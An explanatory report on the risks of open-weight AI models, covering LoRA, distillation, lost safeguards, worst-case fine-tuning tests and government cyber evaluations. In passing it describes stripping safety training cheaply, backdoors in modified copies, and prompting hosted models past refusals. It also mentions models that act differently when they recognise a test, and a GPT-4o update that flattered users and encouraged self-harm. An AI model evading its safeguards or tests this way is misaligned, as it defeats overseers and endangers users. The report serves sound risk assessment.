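Full fine-tuning is the most thorough way to adapt a model. It works like pretraining but uses much less data, and it can change every weight. It takes far more memory than running the model. A common set-up stores about 16 bytes for each weight: the weight itself, a more precise copy, the latest correction to it, and two running averages of past corrections. A model with 70 billion weights would take about 1,120 GB this way, which is the combined memory of 14 H100 GPUs.

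Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, avoids most of this. A network's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W alone and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, and full fine-tuning would train all of them. With LoRA at rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in total, about 0.8% as many as full fine-tuning. The software has to store corrections and running averages only for these numbers.

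A tiny example at rank 1 shows where the saving comes from and what it costs. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (3, 0, 1). Their product BA is a table of nine numbers:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six trained numbers have produced nine corrections, but every row is a multiple of the same pattern. At rank 16, each row is a weighted sum of 16 patterns, which still allows only a small part of the possible changes to a matrix with 4,096 rows. This is often enough to teach a model a style, a format or a task it can nearly do already, but it is less suitable for teaching large amounts of new knowledge. A higher rank allows more varied changes, and even rank 64 trains only 3.1% as many numbers as full fine-tuning.

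After training, the user can add the correction BA to the original weights W, and the adapted model runs at the same speed as the original. They can also keep the correction as a separate file and share it with anyone who has the same base model. For a model with 70 billion weights and a correction 0.8% that size, the file would be about a gigabyte.

LoRA still requires holding the original weights in memory during training. One H100 can adapt a 70-billion-weight model stored with 4-bit weights, but adapting Kimi K3 still takes a room full of expensive equipment, or renting part of one. NTIA judged in 2024 that customising a model usually takes much less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the gap to widen.

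Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a published model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users run models as they find them, with ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can adapt a model on a single machine, using methods such as LoRA.
- Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

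For the largest models, Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because such models are demanding to run and fine-tune. That is reasonable for the adaptation itself, but they also point out that one capable team can publish its modified model for ordinary users to download. The difficulty of modifying a model is therefore a better guide to how soon a modified version will appear than to how many people will eventually have it.

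### Distillation and merging

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, is not only a way to copy a competitor. A developer might use it to get a small model, the student, that runs on cheap hardware and keeps some of the ability of a large one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student trains on text that the teacher has written. Someone with the teacher's weights can also use its probabilities for every possible next token. After "The dog chased the", a passage of ordinary text contains a single right answer, such as "cat". A teacher might give 25% to "cat", 15% to "ball" and 10% to "car", so the student also learns which other words would have been reasonable. Its loss at each position is:

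−Σ q(v) log p(v)

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Customers of a hosted model usually see only text or a few of the probabilities. The host can also close their accounts if it notices what they are doing, but it can't cut off someone who runs the teacher on their own computer.

Merging combines two or more models without training. The simplest method averages them weight by weight, so a weight of 0.30 in one model and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.35 in the merged model. This works best when both are fine-tuned copies of the same base model, because corresponding weights then still have similar functions. Someone could, for example, merge a copy adapted for medical notes with one adapted for Portuguese without having the training data for either.

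### The same base, two months later

Adaptation can also make a model substantially more capable. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 22, 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to the company's page, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training. Z.ai thus did not have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage. The pretraining corpus for the first model of this generation had 27 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026).

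Z.ai's page gives these scores, which are percentages except in the last row:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench (automating tasks) | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| Toolathlon Verified (using many software tools) | 59.9 | 73.0 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (working from a command line) | 81.0 | 88.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 54.7 | 62.5 |
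| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, as a rating) | 1,508 | 1,769 |

Artificial Analysis measured the rating in the last row on the Elo scale, where a 261-point lead normally means winning about 82% of direct comparisons. The score on the company's broader index also rose by seven points, to 60. GLM-5.3 also became much better at exploiting software flaws, more than Z.ai had intended.

The improvement was uneven. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the model's general knowledge scores as less impressive, with 34% accuracy on one test of factual recall, well below other leading models. This is consistent with the idea that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and post-training trains it to use that knowledge in long tasks.

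GLM-5.3's abilities may not all have been present in the base model, since reinforcement learning can teach a model new procedures. But for someone deciding whether to publish weights, it makes little difference whether later training draws out existing abilities or adds new ones. Anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June had a starting point close to Z.ai's own, and a test of GLM-5.2 as released would have understated what those weights could become by August.

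Few of those people could have done what Z.ai did. The company trained the model in many varied environments, which are simulated workspaces where a model attempts tasks and receives a score. In one, the model worked at a machine-learning engineer's computer and had to find out why a training program had slowed down, fix it, and prove that the faster version produced equally good results. Z.ai needed more environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some. A separate AI grader checked that each task was solvable and then scored the attempts. Z.ai built these graders without showing them the reference solution, and counted a grader's verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. The company also had to stop the model from earning rewards through loopholes.

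In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concludes that distilling American models was not a major factor in Z.ai's success, because a company can't get training environments, or the systems to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers. He credits Z.ai's skill, its access to Tsinghua University graduates, and its habit of releasing models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. He considers GLM-5.3's benchmark scores genuine, though he thinks the model is probably narrower than its American rivals and that Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks than its American competitors do.

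So a base model can support more than its first release shows, but getting a lot more out of it took an expert team, many purpose-built tasks and more computing power. Some of this is becoming easier to obtain. Lambert reports that American data companies have been selling their products to Chinese laboratories, possibly including the same environments that American laboratories use, though he is unsure how much they sell. A well-funded group trying to improve a downloaded model might also be able to buy some of what it could not build.

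### Which safeguards survive a download

On its own service, Z.ai screens requests with a classifier, a program that sorts them by how dangerous they look, and monitors the model's written reasoning. Neither protection comes with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can publish filters alongside a model, but that users can trivially switch them off. The main safeguards fare as follows:

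| Safeguard | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Remain until someone removes them |
| Dangerous knowledge the model never learned | Stays missing unless someone supplies it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Lost, unless the user chooses to run them |
| Identity checks, usage limits and account bans | Lost, although a company hosting the model may have its own |
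| Monitoring for misuse | Lost to the developer |
| Labels that a host adds to AI-written content | Lost |
| Repairs to a faulty model | Work only for people who install them |
| Licence terms | Remain, but are hard to enforce |

A model's trained refusals are weak protection by themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an older experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight model with less than $200 of computing. CBS News searched Hugging Face for a term used for models with their refusals removed and found more than 8,000 results. Researchers are trying to build models that resist such changes but have had limited success so far.

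Hosted models have some of the same weaknesses. Researchers have also removed protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, and users can sometimes prompt a hosted model into answering requests it is meant to refuse. But the host can respond. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which OpenAI could not have recalled.

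Licences restrain established companies more than they restrain criminals. Willison notes that Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if their revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. A large hosting business will probably comply because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but someone planning an attack has no reason to.

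Downloading also creates its own dangers. A person who uses a modified copy relies on everyone who changed it, and Casper and colleagues warn that any one of them could have added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Flaws in a popular base model can spread to many products at once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

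The loss of monitoring is partly deliberate. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines can keep patient records away from the developer, and the same privacy protects someone using the model to plan a crime. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers look for indirect evidence instead, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models and modified copies on public websites, but they concede that this would not fully replace direct monitoring.

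### What training code adds

Training code without weights is of very little use to an attacker, who would have to run it for weeks on a great many chips, with a suitable corpus, before having a model to misuse. Publishing it mainly helps other developers build models sooner or more cheaply, which could still be dangerous if it led them to build models that nobody yet knew how to control.

In 2022, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how large this effect was for models like OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper and sold access to it, but had not published the weights or the training code. Two other groups then built similar models. EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. In May, Meta offered the weights of OPT-175B, but only to researchers whose requests it approved. Cottier estimated how much time publication had saved these groups, or would have saved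 them:

| What was or might have been published | Project that benefits | Time saved | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code (not published) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
| GPT-3's training code (not published) | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Large datasets and the code to process them (not available) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's training settings (published) | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

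These estimates are one researcher's judgements, with wide intervals, and nobody can test them directly. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Cottier started from the project's public code history, which began in December 2020 and showed regular work for more than a year. Because EleutherAI was trying to replicate GPT-3, he reasoned that having GPT-3's original code would have saved a good part of that work, probably more than a month. It would not have saved all of it, because developers have to adapt code to their own hardware. Most of the contributors also worked far less than full-time, which made every delay longer.

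For OPT-175B, he used Meta's logbook, which covers about 11 weeks. Meta had more engineers and more experience than EleutherAI, and he assumed it depended less on other people's code. Two weeks would be almost a fifth of the period in the logbook.

Cottier found that developers were much less willing to share their code than their methods. Five of the nine models he studied came without training code, but even the leading laboratories almost always published the training settings. These settings, such as how strongly each error changes the weights, are expensive to find by trial and error. He estimated that knowing all of them saves 8% of the computing cost of replicating a GPT-3-like model (90% interval 1–20%), or about $440,000 for GPT-3. EleutherAI copied GPT-3's settings because it could not afford its own search.

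Cottier estimated that wider access to OPT-175B and the open publication of BLOOM, another large model of 2022, would bring forward progress on practical tasks by about half a month and would hardly affect the training of more advanced models. Leading developers were short of chips and expert staff, and having someone else's older model didn't fix either shortage. He was also 90% confident that late publication of training code would speed up the leaders' next models by no more than a month, since they already had their own private training code. He therefore thought it more important to change what leading developers revealed about new methods than to stop others from publishing code or weights more than a year later.

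That ranking makes sense if the main worry is how fast the most advanced models improve. For someone worried about misuse by small groups, it should probably be reversed, because a small group can use weights the day they are published but would have to pay for a training run to use a better training method.

Cottier's conclusion about weights also depended on a long delay between the release of a closed model and the publication of similar open weights. That delay has since almost disappeared. Open models similar to GPT-3 appeared about two years after GPT-3 itself. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, with scores close to those of the leading closed models, and published the weights later that month.

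Moonshot AI released some of its methods along with the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) lists a technical report, low-level code that speeds up the network's calculations, a library for moving data between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, and tools for running many AI agents at once. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as that of its previous model, Kimi K2. A developer using something like the old design could therefore switch and get the same result with about 60% less computing power, a much larger saving than the 8% that Cottier attributed to GPT-3's settings.

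Cottier thought that publishing code would matter a good deal if it contained large efficiency gains that were new even to the leading developers. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Kimi K3's design was new to those developers, because they rarely publish their own designs.

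## How do developers test the worst that a released model could be made to do?

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on questions that call for long written answers about biological threats. The model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a private copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and the copy scored above the company's estimate for human experts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. An ordinary user of the released model would see the same refusals. But anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, so the higher score matters more for deciding whether to publish them.

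Earlier developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe prompts, which measures only a safeguard that users can remove. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model can do with and without safeguards is wider for larger models, so refusal rates become more misleading as models grow.

Developers use worst-case fine-tuning to try to measure how much dangerous capability misusers could get out of a model. They remove the refusals from a private copy, train it to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, and test the result. Tse and colleagues consider this a necessary step before publishing weights, and say that it gives an upper bound on what misusers could achieve. That slightly overstates the result, because the test shows that the weights can reach the level the testers achieved, but not that another team couldn't get further.

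### OpenAI's simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which few real attackers could match in 2025.

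The team easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a worrying level and thought extra training was unlikely to change that.

They compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of o3, a leading closed model from OpenAI. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the hosted model.

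### Biology

The biology version learned to use a web browser while working on biology problems, since OpenAI had found earlier that browsing substantially improved scores in this area. The four main tests gave these results in 2025:

| Test | What it measures | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (experts' most common answers) | One point above o3, similar to Kimi K2 |
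| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline, below o3, within noise of the three open models |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the baseline and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing errors in unpublished procedures | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the baseline and o3, clearly above the open models |

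The model was good at answering questions but much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Extra training aimed at this weakness did not bring the model up to expert level. Having several copies answer independently and taking the most common answer did not help either.

SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

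OpenAI did not fine-tune its competitors' open models, so the comparison with them was uneven, and some of gpt-oss's lead may come from the fine-tuning rather than the weights. On most of the tests, some other open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing. The team concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

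### Cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 of these challenges, gave it a command line and a web browser, and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested the model on five simulated computer networks, where an attack requires a chain of steps.

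Training barely helped gpt-oss. Its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss on every test, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints.

Most of the improvement in biology had come from removing refusals and adding browsing, but neither helped much with cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing produced something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working.

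An attacker could also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated the value of repeated attempts with this formula:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for attempts that repeat the same mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If p were 5% (an invented figure), an attacker would need about 27 independent attempts for a 75% chance of success, but about 730 if α were 0.5. For gpt-oss on the professional challenges, the team's fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public software for flaws on their own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

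### From the scores to the decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the rule in force at the time, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI committed not to deploy a High model until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk.

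OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions were below High in both areas. OpenAI reported this finding and the comparison with other open models in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish.

A High rating should therefore have stopped the release, since most of the safeguards that OpenAI could have offered stop working once a model is downloaded. However, the company's leadership can overrule the advisory group. It is also unclear which scores would have led to a High rating. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiment's methods and asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them or the reasons for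 them.

This is a serious gap because the verdict may have depended heavily on a single test. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA also overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun the models.

Outside reviewers improved the study. METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent. But OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

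The study's results are now old. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 19%, while GLM-5.3 scored 62.5% a year later. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. A result below o3 was reassuring for a model released in 2025, but we can infer little from it about the open models of 2026.

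### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, published the weights of Inkling in July 2026. The model has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and sound. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company's own staff tested whether the model had dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and how it responded to harmful requests in 17 languages.

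Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. None found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allowed.

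Thinking Machines also fine-tuned a version of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and put it through the same tests of dangerous ability. This version performed about as well as existing open models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those models already posed. Two weeks later, it reached the same conclusion about the smaller model in its *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

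The conclusion is plausible, because Inkling was not the strongest open model available. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that it scored 46.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, against 54.7% for GLM-5.2, which people could already download. But outsiders have little else to go on, because the card gives no scores for dangerous abilities, whether the model's refusals were in place or removed. It does give a score of 98.6% for resisting prompts designed to get around refusals. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

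Judging by Thinking Machines' description, the fine-tuning was also less ambitious than OpenAI's. It removed Inkling's refusals, but the company reports no attempt to make the model better at biology or cyberattacks. So the experiment showed what Inkling could do once it stopped refusing, but not how much more a skilled attacker could teach it.

Thinking Machines did not say what result would have stopped the release. By its own reasoning, clear evidence of material added risk should have stopped it, but the company hasn't defined "material". It plans to publish a more detailed framework that will include stop conditions.

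### Training methods improve after the test

People can apply new methods to a model's weights long after they are published. By August, Z.ai had turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. Even a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 in June, using the methods available then, could easily have missed some of the ability that Z.ai added.

The cybersecurity results for gpt-oss seem especially vulnerable to this problem. Developers have since become much better at training the general skills of managing time, using tools and persisting with a promising approach. Nobody has shown that the newer methods would make gpt-oss a capable attacker, and a fairly small model may have limited room to improve. Still, the failure of OpenAI's training in 2025 is weak evidence about what the same weights could do now.

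Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try some other improvements. Attackers could give the model more specialised software, have several copies divide up the work, or restore scientific knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, post-training, architecture, tools or manner of release changes materially. This would stop a developer from relying on the results for GLM-5.2 when deciding whether to publish GLM-5.3. It does less for weights that are already public, because someone else can discover a better training method, and that would not trigger a retest. A developer could still retest old models as methods improve, and use the results to warn defenders and inform the next release.

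Casper and colleagues point out that tests involving fine-tuning take so much computing power that they are hard to run across the thousands of models on public websites.

### Benchmarks, budgets and real attacks

A high benchmark score can exaggerate a model's danger, because someone who gets a correct answer about a laboratory procedure may still lack the equipment or manual skill to carry it out. A low score can understate the danger if an attacker needs help with only one step. Wallace and colleagues call most of their tests harmless stand-ins for the skills that matter. Their simulated networks were simpler than those of real companies, and their training challenges included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

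Trials with people come closer to measuring what a model adds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading language models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. But the trial measured knowledge, not laboratory work. Wallace and colleagues did not run such a trial with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines does not describe one for Inkling.

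Testers also have limited money and time, and some attackers may have more of both. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cybersecurity tasks when they could generate more text, which suggests that earlier tests with tighter limits had underestimated them. More computation doesn't always help, as OpenAI's biology results show, but testers have to try it to find out.

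The results may also be less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

It is much easier to show that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. According to Zhang, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on the evidence it has when it releases them.

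### Which attacker is the test about?

A score means little unless developers specify who would be using the model. A person in a hurry might attempt a task five times, while a patient group with plenty of computing power might attempt it several hundred times. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 developers and found that they describe attackers in very different levels of detail. The company Magic imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

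Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker before testing, using six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table shows the range of each attribute and the tiers assigned to two invented examples, a radicalised microbiology researcher and a group of five criminals:

| Attribute | Lowest to highest tier | Researcher | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts to redefining what is possible | Runs their own copy of a model | Builds software around models |
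| Knowledge of the subject | None to mastery | Some specific expertise | Knows the basic concepts |
| Organisation | One person or a tiny cluster to a large institution | Works alone | Small group with an informal leader |
| Facilities | Public resources to large-scale sites | Access to a university laboratory | Own purpose-built systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
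| Time | Under a day to over six months | One to six months | One day to a week |

The two examples call for different tests. For the researcher, a tester should measure whether the model helps an expert plan a long project. A microbiology quiz would reveal little, because the researcher already knows the subject. The criminals know less about their target and have little time, so the tester should measure how much the model speeds up their research.

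The tiers still need work. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer AI services, but assigns a tier that means running a model independently. The scheme also allows 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test. It is mainly useful because developers would have to specify an attacker before testing, as medical researchers specify an analysis before a trial. Readers could then see which attackers the developer had ignored.

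OpenAI's simulated attacker had more money than most terrorists have had in the past. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. Few such groups could pay for the training that OpenAI did, but they could download a model that a better-funded team had modified. That team might mean no harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains a model extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI told its reviewers that this case was out of scope.

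## How dangerous are the models that anyone can download today?

The best evidence is about cybersecurity. During 2026, government institutes and private companies tested the leading open-weight models on hacking tasks, often with the same benchmarks. There is less evidence about biology, and very little about attacks that people have carried out with these models.

### The lag behind closed models

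In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched each of two open-weight models with an older closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts this lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. In November 2025, the International AI Safety Report put the general lag at less than a year.

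AISI used 70 tasks that each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. It graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

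The institute also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and the attacker must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

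AISI gives the network results less weight than the results on narrow tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks and because it is hard to tell why a model stalls. The model may have lacked the skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices:

| Models compared | One full run on a simulated network | Each task that both models always solved |
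|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

For the tasks it could do reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. Low prices let an attacker make more attempts, but this helps only with tasks the model is able to complete, because extra runs achieve nothing if they all stall at the same step.

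These tests could be wrong in either direction. AISI did not tune its software to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But its test networks had no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off an alarm, any of which would make a real attack harder.

A longer lag gives organisations with access to closed models more time to find and fix their own weaknesses before open models make the same hacking abilities available without safeguards. In July, AISI could not tell how long open models would take to match the newest abilities. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April, and AISI did not claim that open models would follow them on the same schedule.

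### Four months can be a wide gap

The US government has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that the model's hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The model's overall ability, which includes science, mathematics and software engineering, was close to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

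To get such ratings, CAISI combines results from several benchmarks on a single scale. The difference between two models' ratings gives the ratio of their odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

A model with a 400-point lead has ten times the odds of success. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI then looks for the date when American models first reached the open model's rating.

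A lag in months says little about the size of the gap in ability, as the scores on two hacking benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks from known flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Each flaw has 16 milestones, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. CAISI's score is the percentage of milestones reached. GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about two months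 earlier. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the leading models, which had improved a lot in that time.

The next model was Moonshot's Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI tested together shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own program on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

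Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, and the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. The best two closed models finished six and seven times out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But ten runs are very little data, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

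Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then overtook it. In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

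GLM-5.3 was about as many months behind as GLM-5.2 had been, even though it now had to catch up with the large advance that closed models made in April. That partly answers the question AISI had left open in July. CAISI's comparison also counted models that only vetted users could get as part of the frontier, so the lag behind the closed models available to ordinary customers was probably shorter.

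### Why ratings of the same model differ

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and compares it with Mythos Preview. The study was published on September 29 by Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Kumari. The difference is small enough to be chance.

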